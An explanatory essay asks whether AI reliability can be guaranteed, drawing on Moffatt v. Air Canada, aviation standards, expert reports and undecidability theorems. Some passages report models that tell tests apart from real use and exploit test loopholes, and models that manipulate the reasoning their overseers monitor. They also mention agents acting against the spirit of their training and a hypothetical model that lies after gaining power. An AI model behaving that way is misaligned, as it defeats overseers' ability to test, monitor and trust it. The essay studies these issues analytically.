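# Can the reliability of AI be guaranteed?

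## What it means to guarantee that an AI system is reliable

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it does what its users require, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. Companies now use AI systems to answer customers, move money and write software, so the people who build, buy and regulate them want to know whether anyone can guarantee that these systems will work.

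Mathematicians and engineers already have reliability guarantees for some AI systems, mostly small ones whose correct behaviour someone can specify exactly. On present evidence, no such guarantee will be possible soon for a general-purpose chatbot that should be right about whatever people ask it. Nobody has an exact statement of what "right" means across all those questions, or a method for checking it. Because the systems differ, and so does what is being guaranteed, success with a small system settles little about a large one.

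### Reliability, accuracy, safety and alignment

Engineers defined reliability long before they applied the word to AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" over a given time and under given conditions. Under this definition, someone has to specify what a system is required to do before its failures can be counted.

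Accuracy is an average, so two systems can be equally accurate but fail in different ways. For example, an airline might choose between two chatbots that each state the refund rules correctly in 99 replies out of 100. One is always wrong about refunds after travel and right about everything else, while the other makes errors at random. The airline can fix the first by sending questions about refunds after travel to its staff. It can't do this with the second, which will get through a day of 100 questions without an error only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of how researchers score agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, often over many steps. It argues that a mean success rate hides the difference between predictable and random failure. *Reliability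 Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds that a system behaves reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. A plain accuracy score would usually count that as an error.

Safety concerns the harm a system can cause. A refund chatbot that crashes every afternoon is unreliable but endangers nobody, while an agent that deletes the customer database after completing 99,999 tasks is unsafe despite its excellent record. Pan and colleagues measure the risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to mean a limit on how severe failures get, and they exclude it from their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

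An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goal that people intended. If the airline trained its chatbot to earn high ratings from customers, the chatbot might learn to dependably give them the answer they hoped for. It would then be reliable by the measure the airline chose but misaligned with what the airline wanted. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure value alignment. A guarantee of reliability covers alignment only if the requirement behind the guarantee captures what people intended.

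### The parts of a guarantee

The refund chatbot has a real counterpart. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within days. The airline conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading but did not refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this, treating the chatbot as a part of the website like any other. He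 found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate and ordered the airline to pay 650.88 dollars in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 dollars.

A guarantee against this mistake would need five parts. The first is a property, for example that every reply on bereavement fares agrees with the airline's published rules. The second is a specification, which states the property exactly as something the system must or must not do. The third is a set of operating conditions, the inputs and surroundings for which the claim holds, such as questions in English from visitors to the website under the current rules. The fourth is a strength, such as "always" or "in at least 999 replies out of 1,000". The fifth is evidence. Similarly, Pan and colleagues consider a claim of reliability valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions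 and documented evidence.

The last part is someone who is accountable for a failure. Engineers often leave this out because it doesn't affect whether the claim is true, but it was the part that mattered to Moffatt. A buyer is most likely to hear "Our chatbot is reliable", which contains none of the five parts.

### Five kinds of guarantee for one chatbot

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Suppose the airline replaces free typing with a form that has four fields: ten fare types, five reasons for the request, the number of days since purchase up to 365, and a box for whether the trip is over. That makes 36,500 combinations. Even if a neural network picks the answer, a computer can check each of its answers against the published rules. For larger problems, mathematical methods can check whole ranges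 of inputs together. The result always holds for those inputs, but it doesn't protect a customer who ticks the wrong box or an airline that entered its own rules incorrectly.

**A statistical bound.** If customers type freely, the airline can draw 3,000 of their questions at random and have its staff grade the chatbot's replies. If all 3,000 are correct, the airline may claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at a confidence level of 95%, because a chatbot that failed at least that often would pass the test less than 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is just under 0.05). The confidence level is how often the method would give a correct bound if the airline repeated the whole exercise, not the probability that this chatbot's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The bound holds only if later questions come from the same mix as the sample. Even then, the chatbot could still be wrong every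 time on a rare topic, such as one that 1 customer in 2,000 asks about.

**A limit built into the surrounding system.** The airline can deny the chatbot any power to pay refunds and send every request to a short conventional program that applies the published rules. Pan and colleagues recommend gates of this kind, which sit outside the AI system and which it cannot waive. If the gate is correct and cannot be bypassed, no refund outside the rules goes out, whatever the chatbot writes. But a gate would not have prevented the harm in Moffatt's case, which came from what the chatbot told him. The airline's staff had already refused to pay, as a gate would have. To limit what the chatbot says, the airline would have to let it display only passages that staff had approved, which would make it much less useful. Even then, the chatbot could describe a policy correctly and apply it wrongly to the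 customer at hand, as Mondaq's legal analysis *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The airline might claim that customers will rarely lose money through wrong refund advice and that it will notice when they do. It would support this claim with the 3,000 graded replies, the payment gate, a weekly check of real conversations and a way for customers to complain. None of these would be enough alone. Pan and colleagues describe a similar "reliability case", in which the evidence expires when the model, its documents or its tools change. The strength of such a case depends on the reviewer's judgement, and the reviewer may miss the same hazard that the writer missed. However, critics can see and challenge each step of the argument.

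A guarantee can also be **a promise to pay for errors**. The tribunal imposed this kind on Air Canada, and companies can now buy it as insurance. In Expansión's *Ya existen pólizas de seguro para las alucinaciones de la IA* (2026), Juan Vecino of Harbor, a firm that offers insurance for AI agents in Mexico, puts the annual premium at 1% to 5% of the insured sum, or 200,000 to one million pesos for 20 million pesos of cover. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes a US policy that pays out when an AI tool produces inaccurate output or exceeds its authority. It also covers model drift, a gradual change in behaviour that can make old test results worthless. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* notes that other insurers have written "absolute" AI exclusions into several kinds of liability policy.

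Insurance doesn't change the failure rate, but it gives the insurer a financial reason to estimate it. The premium is a poor guide to that estimate for outsiders, because it also has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit, and because Harbor prices each agent separately, based on what the agent does, how far it acts without supervision and what controls the company has.

### Why neural networks are hard to guarantee

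In a conventional refund program, a programmer writes a line of code saying that a completed trip means no refund, and a colleague can read and check it. *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, by the mathematician Kutyniok, describes a neural network as layers of simple units. In the usual design, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, subtracts a constant and passes the result on if it is positive. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples, and the developers then test the network on examples they had held back. The mathematics does not guarantee that this procedure finds the best possible weights, although in practice it tends to find good ones. If the network has learned the refund rule, the rule is spread across the weights in a form that no programmer wrote and that few people can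 read.

The number of possible inputs is another difficulty. A language model, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, learns to continue text and accepts whatever people type. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible messages only 20 pieces long, so no one can test them all. A proof need not check each message separately, so the number alone does not rule out a guarantee. It is a serious problem because, as Kutyniok stresses, a network's output is often very sensitive to small changes in the input. A correct answer about a trip the customer has "completed" is therefore weak evidence that the answer will be correct when the customer says they "got back yesterday".

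A proof also requires an exact specification of what the system should do. The airline's fare rules are fairly exact, but the chatbot's task is to give a helpful and correct reply to a person in a particular situation, and no one has defined that exactly. Anyone writing a proof would have to decide in advance whether a reply is correct if it states the rule but leaves out the deadline, and do the same for every other case. People who grade a sample can decide as they go, with some disagreement, which is one reason statistical claims can cover more tasks than proofs can.

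Finally, the conditions in which people use a system can differ from those in which developers trained or tested it, which is called distribution shift. A storm that cancels a thousand flights will prompt many questions that were rare in the test sample. The airline may revise its fares, or its supplier may replace the model. In an example from Pan and colleagues, every part seems to work even though a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it.

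### What other fields ask for

Aviation is the usual comparison. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes, ties the permitted probability of a failure to its consequences. A failure that causes passengers physical distress, possibly with injuries, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours on average. For one that seriously injures or kills a small number of people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. For a catastrophic failure, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, it is about once in a billion hours. Test flights alone cannot demonstrate a rate that low, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

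Aviation's figure of one in a billion comes from dividing a total accident allowance among the possible causes. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and that the objective for the future was less than one. The method assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each kill, so each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or less than one accident per billion flight hours. To copy this method, AI developers would need a record of accidents per hour or per task and a list of the ways their systems fail. Pan and colleagues observe that the amount of use behind AI incidents is rarely recorded, so incident counts cannot be converted into rates.

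Under the severity scale, not every system needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If each wrong refund answer cost the airline $650.88, the damages in Moffatt's case, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost it an average of about 65 cents per conversation, which many businesses could afford. The same rate would be ruinous for an agent that sends large bank transfers.

The FAA also asks for more than this number. Designers must assume that single failures will happen, whatever their probability, and show that none of them alone leads to catastrophe. The agency treats a calculated probability as some evidence of compliance, "but not necessarily sufficient" evidence. It also accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and for those systems it relies on a disciplined development process that is more rigorous when the possible harm is greater.

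### Three positions

Pessimists hold that nobody knows how to guarantee the reliability of the AI systems now in wide use, and that no method is close to doing so. They can accept every proof about a small network, because their argument concerns scale and openness. The systems that people most want to rely on have unlimited inputs, vague tasks and changing surroundings. Greater ability does not remove those features, and people tend to give more capable systems broader tasks, which are harder to specify.

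Optimists answer that the problem could still be solved. A neural network is a mathematical object whose every part can be inspected, and Kutyniok reports that mathematicians have proved error bounds for trained networks in many settings, though often specialised ones. She expects a deep enough theory to yield guarantees like those customary elsewhere in engineering. But she also cites results showing that, for certain problems with continuous quantities, such as some image reconstruction tasks, no training method on digital hardware can guarantee any given accuracy. She suggests that analogue hardware might be necessary for these problems. This limit does not apply to a finite table of refund rules. The optimists' main task is to show how, and by when, guarantees for specialised settings can be extended to general ones.

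A third view is that developers should be asked to contain an AI system's failures, not to guarantee that it won't fail. People fly without a promise that nothing on the aeroplane will break, because engineers expect parts to break and limit the consequences. Pan and colleagues similarly ask for failures that are detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. This view suits the refund chatbot well, since a wrong answer costs little and a tribunal can correct it. It suits systems that could cause irreversible harm less well, and the comparison with aviation has a weakness there. Backups protect an aircraft because they seldom fail together. If a second chatbot checks the first, and each independently misses one error in 1,000, both will miss about one in a million, but if they make the same mistakes, both will miss one in 1,000. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which the failures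 of agents built on the same model were strongly correlated. Before applying aviation's approach to AI, developers would have to show that their safeguards fail independently.

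## What surveyed researchers and expert reports say

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), around 60% of AI researchers disagreed that the problems of factuality and trustworthiness would soon be solved. International expert reports have gone further, finding that no known method can guarantee the safety of general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks. These findings concern current methods and don't show that a guarantee is impossible. Several of the people most doubtful about today's models also describe ways to do better.

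### Who answered the survey

The survey was part of a study of the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, the society's president at the time, chose 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics. The society also asked its wider community about the same topics and received 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half came from North America.

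The chapter on factuality describes "most scientists" as pessimistic. The survey supports a narrower claim, because its respondents chose to take part and perhaps only some of them answered this question. If the share who took the questions on factuality was the same as for those on reasoning, just over 55%, the 60% comes to about 157 people. AAAI does not report the number, or whether company researchers answered differently from academics. Company researchers might have, since they are more likely to have seen unreleased systems and have a commercial reason to be hopeful.

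Over 75% of respondents considered the two topics relevant to their own research, so they know the problem well. But people who expect a problem to disappear soon are less likely to build a career on it, which could make this group more pessimistic than AI researchers in general.

### What the respondents doubted

The chapter, chaired by Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, defines a factual AI system as one that "refrains from outputting false statements". On a strict reading, a chatbot that made one false statement a year would not solve the problem, but one that refused every question would. Some respondents probably had a looser standard in mind, such as being right as often as a good encyclopaedia. "Soon" is just as vague, so two respondents who both expected a solution in 2030 could have given opposite answers.

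Trustworthiness is even harder to define, because it also covers whether a system is understandable, robust and respectful of human values. In the survey, 59% agreed that the concept is currently ill-defined. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% called trustworthiness ill-defined and also doubted that anyone would solve it soon. Their doubt may reflect the unclear definition more than the limits of the technology. Some respondents commented that researchers should work on risk and mitigation instead of "solving" the problem, and that it is wrong to call a system trustworthy without considering its context.

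Doubting that the problem will be solved is also different from doubting that reliability can be guaranteed. If a chatbot gets one refund question in 10,000 wrong, the problem is unsolved on the strict reading, but the airline could still support a statistical guarantee of at most one error in 1,000. Conversely, a chatbot might never make a mistake about refunds even though nobody could have proved this before its launch. The 60% figure shows that these researchers expected false statements to continue, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone can guarantee a limit on how often they occur.

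Only 37.4% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, although 71.7% rated explainability and verifiability as very important. The chairs of the reasoning chapter, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, contrast sound formal reasoning, which guarantees correct conclusions from a given knowledge base, with the merely plausible reasoning of language models. They call for research to bring guarantees to language models, especially for autonomous agents.

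In July 2026, sixteen months after the report, Kautz returned to factuality in a video discussion with Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists among the discussion's subjects why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem".

### The international reports

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, world leaders called for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting series of reports. Seventy-five experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, contributed to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024).

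The writers concluded that no known method provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm from general-purpose AI. They considered developers' tests useful as spot checks but not as "quantitative safety guarantees", because a system may behave differently with other users or in other circumstances. They also found it unclear how anyone could obtain such guarantees.

The chance of failure is easier to estimate for narrow AI systems. The writers gave the example of a spam filter, for which engineers can measure the likelihood of false alarms with relatively high confidence. Measuring the likelihood of toxic language from a chatbot is harder because engineers must first agree on what counts as toxic, which depends partly on what the user asked and why. Some nuclear regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million.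 The writers found the methods for making such estimates too immature for general-purpose AI.

Their statement that no single method can provide "full or partial guarantees of safety" goes too far if taken literally. An airline that grades 3,000 random replies from a general-purpose chatbot has a partial guarantee for that one use. The statement is more plausible if it refers to all the uses people might find for such a system. Bengio's report itself notes that restricting a system to a specific use can reduce the risk of unforeseen failures.

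Nearly all of this concerns what methods could do in 2024. The writers came closest to asking what is possible at all when they discussed specifications. Researchers do not know how to state abstract human values in a form they can use to train a general-purpose system, and the writers considered it unclear whether anyone ever could. If no one can, guarantees will stay limited to requirements that people can state exactly, such as refund rules.

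The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems that had achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. It is therefore risky to assume that a system that succeeds at hard tasks will be reliable at easy ones.

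Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. This weakens the evidence for a statistical guarantee. The failure rate in graded refund replies predicts a chatbot's future failure rate only if the chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is grading. The airline can reduce this problem by grading a sample of real conversations, but only after launch.

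A third group of experts met in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, contributed to the resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026). It concludes that no single actor can ensure the reliability of AI agents, because developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for managing the risks. If the refund chatbot becomes an agent, the airline depends on a model it did not train and on tools that other companies can change.

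Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Some of today's unreliability therefore comes from developers not using methods they already have. Companies need a reason to use them, and the document calls for stronger incentives and accountability. It also treats society's ability to withstand failures as a separate research area, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. This fits the view that developers should contain failures.

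### Doubts inside the AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Jo Ling Kent in a CBS News interview that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that "in a purely technical way we have not solved" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Fortune (2026) repeated the remark the next day.

Amodei was explaining why Anthropic would not allow the US military to use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hours earlier, the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. Amodei therefore had a position to defend, although companies seldom exaggerate the faults of their own products. He told CBS News that he did not oppose such weapons categorically, and that Anthropic had offered to help develop prototypes in a controlled environment. His remark was about the models of early 2026, and he did not rule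 out that later ones could be reliable enough.

Amodei gave a reason for the unpredictability in an April 2025 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He wrote that people are right to be concerned that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that his company had not solved interpretability, the problem of explaining why a model does what it does.

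In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". Such a theory would explain how a trained model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Without it, developers have no principled way to infer from their tests how a model will behave in new conditions. Pachocki's example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents respected a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

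Without a theory, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning its models write out before they act. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it out.

Pachocki's forecast covers the near future, but an essay in Scientific American argues that tests can never reliably show how a language model will behave. The essay compares a model that always tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity, then lies. Both give the same answers until that moment, so no earlier test of their answers can distinguish them.

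The argument is correct about tests of this kind, but it applies equally to a human pilot, whose past flights are also consistent with a plan to crash the next one. It also doesn't rule out a guarantee based on other evidence, which researchers could get by looking inside the model for whatever would make it change its behaviour. They mostly can't do this currently, because of the interpretability problem that Altman described, but the argument about tests gives no reason to think that limit is permanent.

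### How optimists expect to do better

Better training may make AI more reliable. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one common training method, developers reward a model when its actions fit a written set of principles. He finds that this can work very well in the average case but depends on which situations the training covered. The method can therefore greatly reduce the failure rate, but it doesn't establish a limit on failures in situations the training missed.

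Respondents to the AAAI survey put the most weight on new designs for neural networks. Research on these was rated important or very important by 73% for factuality and 77% for trustworthiness. The ratings don't show whether respondents expect this research to succeed, and they may reflect doubt that present systems can be repaired. Respondents also favoured, by 61%, research on replacing neural networks with models that people can understand, such as a formula that adds up the effect of each factor. Such a formula is much easier to check, but it can't hold a conversation.

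Others would leave the model as it is and add checks around it. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin claim in a paper to have proved that language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. The paper has not gone through peer review. According to Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Vishal Sikka told Wired that "there is no way they can be reliable", but he also said that engineers can build components around a language model that overcome its limits.

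AAAI describes one such component, which Amazon Web Services already supports. People write rules that an answer must satisfy, and a program checks the model's answers and discards any that break them. An airline could use this to stop a reply that contradicts its refund rules. Like the payment gate, the program can guarantee only what its rules cover, and only if it interprets each reply correctly. Some researchers want to extend this approach to general-purpose AI, as in the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, but they would need an exact description of much more than refunds.

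A more modest idea is to have AI systems indicate how uncertain their answers are. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a method by Peter Coveney of University College London and Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. The method estimates how uncertainty in a network's weights affects some of its predictions. It doesn't require first working out which weights matter most, a hopeless task in a network with billions of them. If the method worked for chatbots, the airline could send the questions with the least certain answers to its staff. But Highfield, who has written with Coveney, cautions that nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's false statements.

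The most ambitious plan is to have AI systems do the research. Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. This could speed up the development of a theory that he does not expect people to reach soon on their own. Automated researchers could also test far more repairs than people have time for.

Fixing known faults does not guarantee reliability. Suppose the airline gives automated researchers a list of ten known faults in its chatbot, and they find a change to its training that removes all ten in tests. The chatbot is now better, but it may have a fault that was not on the list, or the change may have created one. To guarantee reliability, the researchers would have to put a limit on all failures of a given kind, including those nobody has seen.

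People would also have to check the automated researchers' work. Casper and Mindermann warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, which may make the oversight hard for people to verify. How serious this problem is depends on what the AI produces. A small conventional program can check every step of a formal proof without anyone having to trust the AI system that found it, but if the AI finds a better way to train a chatbot, people still have to judge the outcome by testing. Automated research is therefore likely to produce guarantees first for systems that already have an exact specification.

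### The record of predictions

In 2024 experts disagreed about whether more computing power and refinements of existing techniques would be enough to solve problems such as unreliability and factual inaccuracy. According to Bengio's report, several leading companies were betting on greater scale to keep improving performance, while some experts thought substantial advances would require new breakthroughs.

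The companies' bet on AI's abilities has done well, and the limits of the 2024 models in cybersecurity did not last. The 2024 report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann reported that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

Reliability has not kept pace. Casper and Mindermann still describe uncertainty about reliability as a barrier to adopting agents, and Pachocki still lacks a theory to predict how models behave in new conditions. This is evidence against the expectation that scale alone would be enough to make AI reliable, but doesn't disprove it, because companies are still scaling up and failure rates may continue to fall.

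Nobody can score the AAAI respondents' prediction because it has no date or failure rate. They could have predicted, for example, whether by the end of 2027 an airline's chatbot would give wrong refund advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, with staff grading a random sample. That would still be a forecast about performance, and to forecast a guarantee they would also have to predict what evidence the airline could have before the chatbot answered its first customer.

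## The theorems that no program can check every AI system

Theorems prove that no program can correctly predict the behaviour of every other program, and they apply to AI systems because AI systems are programs. Some pessimists argue from this that mathematics rules out guarantees for AI, but the theorems rule out only a single checker that works for all programs. An airline needs a guarantee only for its own chatbot, and it can choose a chatbot that is easy to check.

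### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to decide which will happen, for any program and any input. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year may stop later or may never stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem. Suppose a programmer has written a checker that takes any program and any input and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". She can use the checker inside a new program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever".

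She now gives Contrary its own text. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be right. Adding an exception for Contrary doesn't help, because someone can build a new Contrary around the improved checker. However, the proof doesn't rule out a checker that is right about most programs, or one that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer.

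### From halting to forbidden actions

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to any property that depends on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which a computer can answer by counting.

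The proof shows that a perfect checker of behaviour would also solve the halting problem. Suppose an airline has a program that can tell, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever pay a refund to someone who never bought a ticket. Now take any program M. A programmer can mechanically build an agent that first runs M, without letting M affect anything outside, and then pays such a refund if M finishes. This agent makes the forbidden payment if and only if M halts. The airline could therefore find out whether any given program halts by building the matching agent and checking it. Turing proved that no program can do this for every program, so the airline's checker can't exist.

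Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction, which he credits to Alfonseca and colleagues, and gives a version that replaces M with a search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The agent checks the even numbers in order and makes the forbidden payment if it finds an exception. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the agent would pass any test that anyone has time to run. But nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture.

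These results hold whether or not the agent is intelligent. The Goldbach agent is a few lines of ordinary code, and the theorems apply equally to payroll software, which companies use anyway. So the theorems can't be the reason a chatbot is harder to guarantee than a payroll program.

### What a finite rulebook can certify

Pérez-Acle asks what a gatekeeper could achieve with two finite rulebooks, one for programs it may allow and one for programs it must refuse. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. He proves that if the rule is never to take a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can use such evidence to identify every program that breaks the rule, but not every program that keeps it. A record of a forbidden payment, for example, proves a violation, but a record without one doesn't show what the program will do next.

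Two other requirements are harder still: a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and every request must eventually get an answer. For each requirement, no rulebook can list all the compliant programs or all the violators. If a customer has waited a week for a reply, for example, the program may have failed or may just be slow.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program, so a longer rulebook still fails to certify some safe programs.

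Programs like this are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, watching 32 steps missed 0.2%, and watching 128 or more missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is encouraging for ordinary software, but random programs are a poor model of an agent trained until it passes its developers' checks, because such training could favour agents that misbehave only where nobody checks.

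### How researchers apply the theorems to AI

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than 40 results and sorts them by the cause of the impossibility. Rice's theorem falls under the limits of deduction, which are limits on what anyone can prove with certainty. Other results concern learning from limited experience, different causes that produce identical data, conflicting goals, and calculations that would take too long. The paper concludes that the limits of deduction "deny 100%-guarantees for security".

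That conclusion holds for a procedure meant to cover every system, but not for individual systems. The airline that checked all 36,500 combinations on its refund form has a guarantee that the answers match its rules. The survey's results also vary in strength. Rice's theorem has a full proof, but the survey labels the proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". It lists as unproven the claim that AI decisions can't be explained, because that claim relies on the assumption that an explanation has to be a proof.

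In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no method of verifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once if the systems can carry out any computation and rewrite their own code. A sound method never certifies an unsafe system, and a complete method certifies every safe one. A tractable method takes time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so doubling the size might multiply the time by eight but would not square it.

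An airline could give up completeness, soundness or speed. If it certifies only agents that contain no payment instruction, its method is sound and quick but incomplete, because it rejects agents that would have used the instruction properly. If it certifies every agent that passes 3,000 tests for forbidden payments, it approves all the safe agents but also some unsafe ones. If it checks everything a finite agent could do, it makes no mistakes but may never finish.

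Giving up completeness is often acceptable. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run in the core of an operating system. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones, which programmers can rewrite in a form it accepts. The same policy would currently keep out every general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can prove that one meets a broad requirement such as giving only correct answers. How restrictive the policy is therefore depends on how many useful systems people learn to build in a form that can be proved to meet its requirements.

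Gumbau Mezquita argues for the stronger claim that a program can certify the lasting safety of a system that rewrites itself only if the system eventually stops changing what it does. This doesn't follow from his theorem, which concerns a method for deciding all cases. Suppose the airline has proved that two versions of its refund program are safe, and the program switches between them every night. It never stops changing, yet it is provably safe forever. A system that invents its own changes is much harder to certify, but its designers could require it to prove that each change is safe before adopting it. It would then have to reject good changes for which it finds no proof.

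### The claims that safe AI is impossible

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and argues that a "safety-critical AI system" is logically impossible. He reasons that safety engineers must list every way a system can fail, but people use machine learning precisely when they can't list all the rules.

Neither premise holds in general. Even in aviation, when a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA relies on a disciplined development process rather than a complete list of the system's failures. People also use machine learning for tasks where they can state the requirement exactly but don't know how to meet it. The rules of chess, for example, define checkmate completely, but no one can write down all the rules for choosing good moves. Yao's argument is more convincing for requirements such as "avoid harm", which nobody can state exactly.

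Yao supports his view with several theorems, one of which is meant to show that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so a random choice of weights would have no chance of producing one. In the proof, he defines a safety margin that must stay above some threshold, and claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push it below. But he also states that the margin varies continuously with the weights. If the threshold is 1 and a network has a margin of 2, sufficiently small changes leave the margin above 1, so all the networks close to it are safe too, and together they fill a positive volume. Yao's own simulation is consistent with a positive volume. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 0.372%, or about 186, met his safety threshold, whereas he should have found none if the volume were zero.

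Another of Yao's theorems relies on counting functions. A system with four yes-or-no inputs can face 16 situations, and there are 65,536 possible functions that assign a yes-or-no output to each situation. Yao assumes that exactly one of these functions is safe. But if safety requires only that the system refuse in one dangerous situation, half of them, or 32,768, are safe. Even a rare function can be easy to build, since only one function adds two numbers correctly and every calculator computes it.

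Yao makes a stronger argument when he shows that checking a sufficiently flexible system can be as hard as checking that a logical formula is true in every case. No known method for this is always fast. But the result concerns the worst case, and researchers have verified a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions, though this took considerable computing time.

Yao's second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), extends the claim to any network design flexible enough to approximate every continuous function. Yao treats places where the output changes sharply as catastrophic failures and argues that useful networks must be full of them. But many sharp changes are correct. If customers have 90 days to claim a refund, a program should switch from yes to no on day 91. Yao also counts as failures the boundaries between the linear pieces of a common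 kind of network, where the output doesn't jump and only its slope changes. He is right that tiny changes to an input can make real networks fail, but this doesn't show that every useful network must fail in a harmful way.

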